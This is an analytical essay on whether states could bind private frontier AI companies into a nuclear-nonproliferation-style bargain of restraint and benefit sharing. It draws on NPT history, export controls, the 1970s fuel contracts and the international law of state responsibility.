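# Binding private AI companies into a nonproliferation bargain between states

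## The nuclear bargain and the companies that now hold frontier AI

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), nearly every state without nuclear weapons promised not to get them. In return, those states received a right to civilian nuclear technology, a promise of help with it, and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

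*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who have held up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a model for AI.

The nuclear bargain would be hard to copy for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them) because companies own most of it. In 1968 governments owned the weapons, so a government that promised not to hand them over was making a promise about its own behaviour. A government that offered other states access to frontier AI, or assured them that nobody would release a dangerous version, would be making promises about firms it does not own.

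### What the parties exchanged

The NPT has two classes of member. The nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), bars each nuclear-weapon state from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Article II bars each non-nuclear-weapon state from receiving or making such weapons and from seeking help to make them.

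Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, under which the IAEA inspects and accounts for nuclear material to make sure that none of it goes into bombs. The duty covers all peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere", regardless of who owns the reactor. The article also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards.

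Article IV sets out the treaty's main benefit. All parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The article specifies no quantity, price or date, and the parties have never settled what it covers. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, observed that most foreign ministries, including those of Iran and the United States, took the right to cover even fuel-making that brings a state to the brink of having a bomb. Sokolski preferred a narrower reading, in which the right holds only in conformity with Articles I and II and so excludes any activity that inspectors cannot reliably safeguard. An AI treaty with an equally vague clause would invite the same kind of dispute over whether "access" means using a model, holding a copy of it or having the means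 to train one.

Article V, on peaceful nuclear explosions, was far more exact. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use such explosions for digging canals and for mining. Non-nuclear-weapon states were to get the benefits at a charge "as low as possible" that excluded research and development. This is the NPT's only rule on price, and it has never been applied. Sokolski notes that no state ever applied for the service or offered it, because cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost more than using conventional explosives.

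Under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every party must pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but there is no deadline for results. The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this partly to the Iran war and partly to the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned those powers not to assume that other states would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

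Even so, only nine countries have the bomb. Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, gives much of the credit to things outside the treaty text: American and Soviet protection for allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, sanctions, the threat of force, and a norm that developed over decades. In its early years, he writes, the NPT was more a signal than a barrier. An AI agreement that copied only the treaty's articles would therefore leave out the stronger part of the arrangement.

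Two kinds of promise in the treaty are useful for thinking about AI. A restraint promise is a pledge that a dangerous capability will not be built, shared or released, as in Articles I and II. A delivery promise is a pledge that other states will get access to a technology or its benefits on stated terms, as in Articles IV and V. In an AI bargain, delivery would mean benefit sharing, which is deliberate action to give other countries access to AI, the resources for making it, or the money it earns. The recipient state is the one that accepts limits on its own AI development in return. The home state is the one whose law governs the company that develops a frontier model.

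### Who owns frontier AI in late 2026

The United States and China are the home states that matter most. Researchers counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, according to Quartz's summary of their annual industry survey. They put Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percentage points ahead of its best Chinese competitor as of March 2026.

The owners of the American companies are mostly private investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by September Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, and OpenAI more than $180 billion from roughly 230. Anthropic's backers included Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds, so foreign governments own part of an American AI company. The technology writer M.G. Siegler estimated that Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia would together own about 46% of OpenAI once all promised investments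 went through. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies it as a Delaware company with its offices in San Francisco. Anthropic went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through the votes attached to a special class of share. The US government has also looked at becoming an owner of an AI company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, covered one such idea in July. A 5% stake would normally give a government some of the profits but very little control.

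China's government has put in much more money. Quartz gives an estimate of $184 billion from government guidance funds to Chinese AI firms since 2000. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in a single round from a group that included powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, among the investors. But state money in a firm is poor evidence of who decides what the firm does. An earlier round had strengthened the founder's hold on DeepSeek, as Jiang (2026) reported in June in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

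### What an owner can take back

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so a company can later withdraw access only if it has kept the weights to itself.

With hosted access, customers use the model over a network and the weights stay with the company. The company can close an account, block a country, swap in a weaker model or raise the price, all within minutes. If it gives one customer a copy of the weights under contract, it can later cancel the licence and stop sending updates, but the copy keeps working unless the customer deletes it. Nobody can recall open weights, which a company publishes for anyone to download. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, easily and cheaply removes a model's safety guardrails.

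This puts promises of restraint at odds with promises of delivery. Restraint is easiest to maintain when the company keeps the weights and can cut off anyone's access. A recipient state that wants secure delivery would prefer a copy in its own data centre that no foreign company or government can switch off.

### Conduct, price and delivery

A home state cannot fully promise three things about a frontier company.

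A government cannot fully promise how a private company will behave, because the company makes its own decisions. The government can threaten to punish violations. It can also require a license, which makes an activity illegal without prior permission and can carry conditions or be withdrawn. But a company can publish a model's weights with one upload, and a later fine does not bring them back. Thieves or a disgruntled employee could also release the weights of a company that obeys every rule.

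The government also cannot fully promise the price. Under Article V, the nuclear powers could leave research costs out of the charge because they had already paid for the research with public money. Investors pay for most of the research at an American AI company and expect a return, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company could agree to tiered pricing, in which buyers pay different prices for the same product, usually according to national income. Or the government could cover the difference, but it would be promising money that future legislatures would have to approve. A price commitment also requires a fixed product, but AI products change, and a company can keep its list price while quietly serving a slower or older model.

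Delivery can fail because the company leaves a market, runs short of chips or goes bankrupt. It can also fail because the company's own government orders it to stop, often through export controls, which are laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons without a licence. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing warned investors that future orders or legislation could restrict it from serving China-linked customers. Export controls also played a part in the shutdown of two AI models in June 2026. A home state will not readily give up the power to issue such orders, because it needs that power to keep its promise of restraint. Any promise of delivery it makes will therefore include an exception for these orders, whether written or not.

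### An invented case

Suppose a home state, Norland, has one frontier company, Castell. A poorer country, Sorava, signs a treaty with Norland. Sorava agrees not to train any model above a stated size and lets inspectors into its data centres. In return, Norland promises that for ten years Soravan hospitals, schools and ministries will get hosted access to Castell's best model on affordable terms, and that Castell's most dangerous models will stay restricted. Sorava initially pays $40 million a year. Norland owns no shares in Castell, and Castell has signed nothing. If Castell had signed alongside the two governments, the treaty would be a hybrid instrument, one in which both states and companies take on commitments or formal roles.

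Suppose Castell publishes the weights of a restricted model. Sorava can download them, but so can every country that accepted no limits, even though Sorava had to restrain itself to get access. Whether Norland has broken its word depends on two legal ideas. Attribution is the test for when an act counts as the act of a state, and a private company's decision may well fail it. Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent a harm, but not to guarantee that it won't occur. If Norland owed only due diligence, and it had a sensible licensing law with inspectors to enforce it, it may have fully kept its promise even though Sorava lost what it bargained for. Sorava might have asked beforehand for jurisdictional certification, in which an international body approves a state's whole regulatory system instead of individual firms or products. Sorava would then have known how good Norland's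 law was, but certification would not have stopped the upload.

In another year Castell raises the price tenfold, to $400 million. This is the easiest of the three events to repair, because Norland can pay the extra $360 million. Whether Norland has to pay it depends on what "affordable" meant, and Castell will point out that it never agreed to that word.

Castell could also stop serving Sorava altogether. If the company did this for its own reasons, Norland will say it had no power to prevent it. If Norland ordered the cutoff, Norland itself has breached the treaty and will plead national security. In both cases, Sorava's hospitals lose the model the same afternoon. Sorava can withdraw from the treaty, but under a clause like the NPT's Article X it would first have to give three months' notice, and it would then start building its own AI several years late.

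### Whether ownership is the right test

Critics of the nuclear comparison can cite Castell as strong support. A state that promised not to transfer warheads held them in its own arsenal, under its own officers. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models that firms built in 2023 against two that governments built, and argue that governments lack a monopoly on the chips, talent and know-how. The figures are old, but companies still lead the field. Horowitz and Kahn add that companies earn money by spreading their products, whereas no government ever wanted to spread its warheads. They describe the nuclear regime as in essence an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. Uranium and plutonium fit that description, but software does not, and Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips do, given large-scale smuggling and Chinese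 efforts to catch up. On this view, Norland is promising conduct it does not control, and Sorava's neighbours can get the technology elsewhere.

The reply is that a bargain requires states to control an activity, and ownership is only one way to do so. Under Article III of the Nonproliferation Treaty, safeguards already follow a state's territory, jurisdiction and control, and private firms were part of the nuclear trade too. Klyman and Piliero themselves point to space law, which makes countries responsible for the activities of their commercial entities. The US government can regulate Anthropic without owning shares in it, whereas the Gulf funds that own part of the company cannot license or forbid anything it does.

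The reply mostly succeeds on restraint, but Article III of the NPT places its safeguards duty on the states that renounced nuclear weapons, while the frontier AI companies are based in states whose position resembles that of the nuclear powers. An AI treaty would have to impose that duty on the companies' home states instead, which the nuclear powers did not accept for themselves in 1968.

The cartel argument holds up better. Controlling Castell would achieve little if a rival in another country published something just as good, so the United States and China would both have to join the bargain. Computing power still looks like the best thing to control. Robichaud called it the likely limiting factor and said it is concentrated in clusters that outsiders can locate and observe. Companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to it, so they evidently have not found a way to do without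 it.

A state that controls a company without owning it has the least power when it needs the company to deliver a service, because most government powers over private firms are powers to forbid. Norland can end Castell's service to Sorava with a single order. But to keep that service running for ten years at a price Sorava can pay, Norland would need a contract with Castell, a law that compels supply, or a great deal of public money.

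## How the nuclear regime dealt with private suppliers

Only states can join the NPT, but the nuclear industry also included private companies. Although states owned the warheads, contractors ran many of the plants that made them, and by 1968 companies were selling reactors abroad. The regime was much more successful at restraining these companies than at getting them to deliver.

### What companies did in the nuclear business

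The US government had three plants for enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the 0.7% found in nature to 2 or 3% for a typical power reactor, or above 90% for a bomb. In 1975 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reported that the plants dated from the weapons programme and that private companies operated them under contract. Britain later had a private company, part-owned by Lockheed Martin, manage and maintain its warhead stockpile, according to Masters in *Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2009 article on corporations and the bomb.

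Contractors like these pose little difficulty for a treaty. The company runs the plant, but the government owns it and the bomb material it produces, and decides where that material goes.

On the civilian side, by contrast, American companies had been able to own reactors since 1954 and nuclear fuel since 1964. A White House note in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes how uranium passed between owners. Firms such as Anaconda Copper mined it, a chemical company turned it into a gas, a government plant enriched it, and General Electric or Exxon made it into fuel. Enrichment was the only step the government kept for itself.

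Companies also sold the reactors. General Electric had sold eleven to eight countries by the end of the 1960s, according to *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby 1979), a study for the US Department of Energy. The French and Swedish governments directly helped form their national reactor builders in those years, but West Germany's Kraftwerk Union formed without direct government participation. A government that joined the NPT in 1970 might therefore have to answer for exports by companies it did not own, much as Norland would for Castell.

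### From a treaty clause to an export licence

Article III.2 of the NPT bans the supply of nuclear goods without safeguards. It covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce nuclear material, but it does not specify which equipment qualifies and places no duty on the companies that make it.

Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what the clause covered. According to the Zangger Committee (2026), they wanted rules that would preserve fair commercial competition. Without a common list, if one government refused a sale, the buyer would order from another country's company. The states produced a "trigger list", so named because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty had to accept inspections, promise not to use the goods for explosives, and pass them on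 only to buyers who also accepted safeguards.

The committee's understandings have no status in international law, according to its own history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Each member declared separately that it would apply them through its own export laws. The committee now has 39 member states.

The companies came in through that national legislation. McManus and Marshall (1980), in *United States Nuclear Export Controls*, describe the American procedure, which they knew from working at the US arms control agency:

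1. The exporter applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sent the application to the State Department and four other agencies.
2. The agencies had 15 days to give first views. The Energy Department checked, where necessary, that an agreement with the buyer's government covered the sale and that the buyer would guard the goods properly.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the application, the State Department circulated a draft finding that the export would not harm American security. The other agencies had ten days to reply, and disagreements could go up to the president.
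4. The commission could issue the licence only after it had the agreed finding and had satisfied itself that the export met the legal criteria. If it could not, the president could still authorise the sale by executive order.

A nuclear exporter dealt with a regulator in its own country, not with the NPT. Exporting without a licence was illegal under that country's law, whether or not the treaty applied to companies.

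In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, having used technology and materials from other countries in its preparations. Supplier governments responded by forming a second club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines are also voluntary. It added conditions, such as a buyer's promise not to copy a supplied plant. After Iraq bought industrial equipment for a secret weapons programme, the group extended its controls in the early 1990s to dual-use goods, which have both ordinary industrial and nuclear uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) now has 48 member governments. Its guidelines also include catch-all controls, which let a government stop the export of an unlisted item if it seems bound for a weapons programme.

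An AI treaty could copy this method. The parties would agree on a list of models, chips or services, each would write the list into its licensing law, and the companies would answer to their own regulators. The suppliers agree on changes to their list once a year, and the latest change altered the temperature range for a type of industrial turbine. Yearly updates may be too slow for frontier AI, which changes much faster than turbines do.

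### Buying a bomb programme from private firms

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan set up a network to obtain uranium enrichment equipment despite these controls. It spread orders for dual-use items across many private companies. Masters lists suppliers in Malaysia, Singapore, Turkey, South Africa, Switzerland, South Korea, Dubai, Germany and Britain. Some suppliers apparently knew what their products were for, while the network misled others about who would receive them, and some of the sales were legal.

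Weak national law explains part of this, because a buyer who can choose among countries will choose the one that scrutinizes sales least. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and according to Masters, the network had a company called SCOMI Precision Engineering incorporated there to make parts to order for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas.

But Khan also bought in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, which already had experience with export control. The lists of controlled goods lagged behind the technology. The Zangger Committee added detail on centrifuge enrichment only in February 1984, to catch up with a decade of technical change, and the suppliers' dual-use controls came years later. A licensing officer could not easily stop an ordinary-looking machine part that was not on any list and had a false address on its paperwork.

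### Resolution 1540 and Masters's remedies

In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which applies to every state, whether or not it has joined the NPT. States must not help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, get weapons of mass destruction. They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making or transferring such weapons. They must also control related materials, and this is the duty that reaches ordinary manufacturers. The resolution does not name dual-use goods. Its oversight committee later interpreted "related materials" to include them, though Masters doubts that the committee had the authority to define the term.

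The resolution still places no duty directly on a company. Its effect depends on each state passing and enforcing a law, and the early results were poor. Masters cites an estimate that by mid-2006 states had met on average 22.2% of the provisions on borders and exports. Only 69 states had control lists, and only 53 of those had laws that allowed them to update the lists. These figures are old, and a count of laws is weak evidence of enforcement.

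Masters argues that a new treaty on companies and dual-use goods would do little, because the states that cause the trouble could refuse to sign it or fail to carry it out. Technical help from the IAEA would be more useful, because it would strengthen states that lack the skills to control exports and expose those that had been using incompetence as an excuse. For unwilling states, Masters favours Security Council sanctions. The IAEA could also place its own staff alongside national customs officers, but Masters expects governments to reject that as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

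Another approach is to punish the companies directly. The Security Council had already imposed sanctions on non-state actors suspected of supporting terrorism, and it could freeze the assets of firms that supply weapons programmes. This would deter a multinational with property in many countries. It would be much less effective against a firm whose assets are all in a state that ignores the Council, and the owners of a sanctioned company could close it and open another. International criminal charges against executives would also depend on a state arresting them. Masters concludes that regulating companies directly would help only marginally, because enforcement would still rely on compliant states.

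That conclusion is persuasive, but the article puts too much weight on noncompliant states. Several of Khan's suppliers worked in countries with experienced regulators, and better laws in Malaysia would not have helped a German official who had been given a false end-user. AI has an advantage here because the developers of frontier models are few and well known, while the makers of useful machine parts were scattered across the industrial world. But a single leak would do more damage, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product at once, whereas Khan needed years of deliveries to assemble a plant.

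### The 1974 fuel contracts

Governments should have found it easiest to deliver nuclear fuel where they owned the enrichment plants. In 1974 the United States was the only country selling uranium enrichment abroad on a large scale, and it sold through a federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC's stated policy was to supply fuel for a reactor's working life, on essentially the same terms for foreign and American customers.

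In 1973 the AEC began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery and commit to at least ten years of supply. Those who needed first deliveries between July 1978 and June 1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. European utilities showed little interest until the last weeks, then rushed to sign. The GAO measured demand in megawatts, the combined output of the reactors that the AEC would have to supply with fuel.

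| Position on 30 June 1974 | American customers (MW) | Foreign customers (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts already signed | 205,000 | 68,000 | 273,000 |
| Requests waiting | 16,000 | 75,000 | 91,000 |
| Total demand | 221,000 | 143,000 | 364,000 |

The three plants could support about 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if the AEC changed how it ran them. The AEC was therefore at least 44,000 megawatts short. On 9 June it stopped signing long-term contracts but made exceptions for one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran, because President Nixon had promised them. Neither Egypt nor Israel was then a party to the NPT.

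On 6 August the AEC announced how it would allocate the remaining supply. It gave standard contracts to all 15 waiting American requests and 33 of the 78 foreign ones. It offered the other 45 foreign requests conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators approved recycling plutonium from used fuel, which would stretch the supply.

The AEC had also abandoned its rule of first come, first served. Under that rule Japan would have received 25 standard contracts and all of Western Europe just one, so officials moved five from Japan to France, Germany and Spain. They moved a sixth to the Puerto Rican utility, the only American customer that would otherwise have gone without one. Mexico received two standard contracts, rather than the conditional ones it would have received under the old rule, because it had already concluded agreements with the United States and the IAEA on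 fuel for two named reactors.

Nixon issued a statement the same day assuring the 45 that the United States would supply their fuel in any event. He resigned three days later. He also lacked the power to keep the promise on his own, because the AEC would not sign contracts that required new government plants unless Congress agreed. The administration wanted private industry to build the next plant, for around $3 billion, but the GAO found that no company had firmly committed to building it.

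The feared shortage never came. Montange (1986), in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, argues that the AEC's own rules had created much of the demand, because utilities had to order eight years ahead and so asked for the most they could need. Reactor orders then collapsed, and by 1985 the non-communist world had nearly twice the enrichment capacity it was using. Neff and Jacoby report that 25 of the 27 conditional contracts that customers signed were terminated, some because the customer had taken over someone else's firm contract. The other two, both South Korean, became firm.

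The episode damaged other countries' trust in the United States. In *Memorandum From David Elliott of the National Security Council Staff*, a 1975 White House memo, Elliott called it a "debacle". He reported that Britain had cancelled American contracts and gone to the Soviet Union, and that Brazil was turning to West Germany because it no longer considered the United States reliable. Elliott was pressing for a quick decision on new capacity and had reason to stress the harm from delay. Still, Brazil had received only conditional contracts, and McManus and Marshall note that its German deal included plants for enrichment and for reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. A restraint policy is most meant to contain these technologies.

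Only the home state broke the expectation here, since no private supplier had refused anything. The state did not clearly violate the NPT, because Article IV was too vague for buyers to enforce and some of the disappointed buyers had not joined the treaty. The buyers had a better argument under separate agreements with Washington that promised "equitable access" to American enrichment. American officials had for years explained this as first come, first served, but then applied it differently.

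A government rationing scarce computing power would face the same choice and would probably serve every domestic customer first, as the AEC did.

### Iran's stake in Eurodif and the reactors at Bushehr

Under the shah, Iran tried several ways of securing a nuclear supply. A document from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020) shows that Iran's two exempted American contracts required advance payments. The contracts also recorded that the two governments had not yet concluded the agreement that would let the AEC deliver the fuel.

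Iran also bought into a foreign supplier, Eurodif, a French-led consortium that built an enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. After the two governments signed a cooperation agreement in 1974, Iran undertook in February 1975 to lend $1 billion to France's atomic energy commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment, according to French court findings in vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. Iran also took 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, according to a document quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. Its indirect stake in Eurodif was therefore 10%.

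Iran never received any enriched uranium. Iran broke the arrangement first, because the government that took power in the 1979 revolution initially had no interest in nuclear energy and cancelled the shah's orders. Iran then wanted its loan back with interest, while France argued that Iran owed money for the cancelled services. Eurodif and other companies went to court to freeze the repayments. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), citing Iran's state news agency, reported that France returned $330 million in November 1986. The Arms Control Association dates the final settlement to the end of 1991 and puts Iran's total reimbursement at $1.6 billion. Iran kept its shares.

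Article IV played no visible part in this. Iran recovered its money because a state had guaranteed the debt owed to it, and recovery still took more than a decade. Its shares brought it no fuel. The foreign funds that own part of Anthropic should not count on their shares to secure its service either.

The reactor project at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, was a more ordinary commercial sale. The German company Kraftwerk Union began building two reactors there for Iran in the mid-1970s but pulled out in 1979, after the revolution, saying that Iran had stopped paying. When Iran later wanted the work finished, the German government, by most accounts, kept the company from going back because of American pressure. Russia eventually completed one reactor, which began supplying electricity in 2011. The company therefore left for a commercial reason, but its home state then helped to make the departure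 permanent.

Iran was an NPT party throughout. Under Article IV, it could complain that Germany was obstructing peaceful nuclear trade, but the article did not oblige Kraftwerk Union to work without pay or Germany to send a replacement. Framatome, which built reactors for France, was in a stronger position than either government's diplomats. After Iran dropped its nuclear programme, the company used the arbitration clause in its contract and won an award in July 1985, according to vLex's *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome*. It then asked the French courts to freeze Iranian money held in France.

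### The half that governments controlled

Two American government papers from this period considered what would change if companies owned the next enrichment plants. The State Department's *Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Implications of Proposal to Have Next Enrichment Plants* (1975) found that private ownership would not weaken nonproliferation restraint. Private plants would need the same export licences as government ones, and their foreign customers would need the same intergovernmental agreements. The department was defending a decision the president had already made, but its reasoning was sound, because a law against exporting something without permission works the same way whoever owns the plant.

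The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, from late 1974, warned that private ownership would leave decisions about new supply capacity to the companies and so limit what Washington could arrange with other countries. The group thought full government control would be most responsive to foreign policy, but it would be expensive and Congress might not fund it.

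Governments therefore controlled the restraint half of the bargain, at least within their own borders and as far as they enforced their own laws, but they did not control delivery. Companies were only part of the reason, since the decade's worst failure came from plants owned by the US government. A state that nationalised its frontier AI company would remove the risk that a private owner refuses to deliver, but it could still run short of capacity or lose a budget vote.

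Governments' power to restrain suppliers also made delivery less reliable. In 1977 Canada withheld uranium that Japan and others had already contracted to buy. The following year Congress barred major nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states that did not accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. This condition went beyond Article III.2. Neff and Jacoby describe the Canadian and American changes as partly retroactive. Both governments had serious reasons for them after India's test, but a customer who had built a reactor on the old terms had to accept the new ones or find another supplier.

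Mexico's place in the 1974 queue suggests that a recipient state should ask for specific agreements. Mexico's agreements with the United States and the IAEA named the reactors and the supplier, and they helped it more than the general right in Article IV. They still did not guarantee delivery, because the IAEA expressly accepted no financial responsibility if the AEC failed to deliver.

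## What a state answers for when a company acts

If Castell publishes the weights of a restricted model, Sorava will take its complaint to Norland, because Norland signed the treaty and Castell did not. Sorava must then prove that some conduct was attributable to Norland and that this conduct breached one of Norland's international obligations, which are the two elements of a state's wrongful act under the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

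The Articles are not a treaty. The International Law Commission (2007), the UN body of legal experts that wrote them, was divided over whether to propose a treaty, so it first asked the General Assembly to take note of the text. Some members expected the Articles to be influential anyway, because the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, already relied on earlier drafts. Courts now cite the Articles routinely.

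### When a company's act becomes the state's

With narrow exceptions, international law does not attribute private conduct to a state, even when the conduct is that of a company registered there. This is partly because companies and individuals act on their own behalf.

Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, legislatures, courts and local governments. This includes Norland's export control office but not Castell. A laboratory that Norland ran as part of a ministry would also be an organ.

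National law can also give a private body governmental authority, as when a security firm runs a prison. Article 5 attributes the body's conduct to the state while it acts in that role. If Norland's law let Castell decide which foreigners could receive an export licence, those decisions would be attributed to Norland, but Castell's pricing decisions would not.

Under Article 8, a state answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ read control narrowly in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court did not attribute their abuses to the United States because it had not controlled the particular operations. Owning shares in a company is not enough either. China would therefore answer for a DeepSeek model release if the government ordered it, but not merely because of state investment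 in the company.

Finally, under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges that conduct and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. The ICJ held that this made the occupation an act of Iran. A Norlandic minister who merely congratulated Castell on its upload would not have adopted the upload on the state's behalf.

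### Due diligence

Even if the upload is Castell's act alone, Norland failed to regulate Castell, and a state can breach international law by failing to act. Courts most often judge such failures by the standard of due diligence.

In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 people died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the ICJ held Albania responsible in *Corfu Channel* (1949). The court found that Albania must have known about the mines, because it watched the channel closely, and should have warned the ships. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The court awarded Britain about £844,000, but Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

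*Pulp Mills* (2010) is closer to the AI case because it involved companies. Uruguay had authorised two foreign firms to build mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators as well as public ones. A state must also assess a project's environmental impact beforehand if it could do significant harm across a border. Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before authorising the mills, but Argentina did not prove that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution. The court treated its finding that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly as a sufficient remedy, and the one completed mill stayed open.

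Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state meets it by regulating competently, even if a restricted model still gets out. Under a duty of result, the state would break its promise if the model got out, however careful it had been.

A treaty duty to "prevent" something may require a state only to make reasonable efforts, even if they fail. In 2007 the ICJ read the Genocide Convention's duty to prevent genocide this way, as a duty of conduct. It found that Serbia had breached the duty at Srebrenica but awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have averted the killings. A recipient state could likewise prove that a home state regulated negligently and still receive no money if it could not show that proper regulation would have averted the harm.

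### What existing law asks of AI home states

Lawyers have begun to apply these rules to AI. Talita Dias, in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, writes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight. A state would have to try to prevent or reduce harm to foreign governments and to people and companies abroad. Truby, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, uses due diligence and the duty to prevent cross-border harm to argue for coordinated action before a crisis.

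Neither of these arguments makes the company itself answerable under international law. *From Compute to Coercion* expressly avoids that claim and proposes that states meet their own duty by regulating companies that supply computing power. States could require those companies to identify customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access in defined cases. The burden would depend on how severe and likely the harm was, what the provider knew and how much control it had.

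*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025, Michigan Journal of International Law) argues, more ambitiously, that states already have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. It derives this duty from the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which it treats as a general principle of international law. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could cause irreversible harm.

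Both parts of this argument are open to dispute. States do not agree that the precautionary principle is binding law, and in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ said only that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the river treaty. The court also refused to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so it is uncertain whether a Soravan could invoke the right to life against Norland. The precautionary principle also does not specify which measure a state must take, so a government could cite it to justify either a reporting rule or a complete ban.

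Dias identifies further limits on the due diligence argument. State responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, but AI agents may behave unpredictably. No central body enforces the rules, and political divisions often paralyse the UN Security Council. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that the law remains underdeveloped on who should pay for cross-border AI harm and how victims would get a remedy.

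The objection that a state could not foresee the harm has weakened. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts in response to technology company leaders' own warnings about AI. A home state whose leading companies publicly describe a danger can hardly claim, as Albania did in the Corfu Channel case, that it did not know.

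A home state that left a plainly dangerous model unregulated would probably breach existing law if serious harm followed abroad. But the law is too vague to settle which models the state must license or how secure the weights must be, and it creates no general duty to sell AI to anyone at any price. An AI treaty would have to spell out the duty to restrain companies and add a new promise to supply AI.

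### Three ways to write the promise

An AI treaty could use any of three model clauses:

- **Own conduct:** "The state shall not release a restricted model." This resembles Article I of the NPT and suits a government that holds the dangerous thing itself.
- **Measures:** "The state shall take all appropriate measures to ensure that companies under its jurisdiction do not release a restricted model." This is normally a duty of conduct, as a seabed tribunal held of a similar duty in 2011.
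- **National activities:** "The state is responsible for national AI activities, whether government bodies or companies carry them out." On its usual reading, this makes the company's conduct count as the state's.

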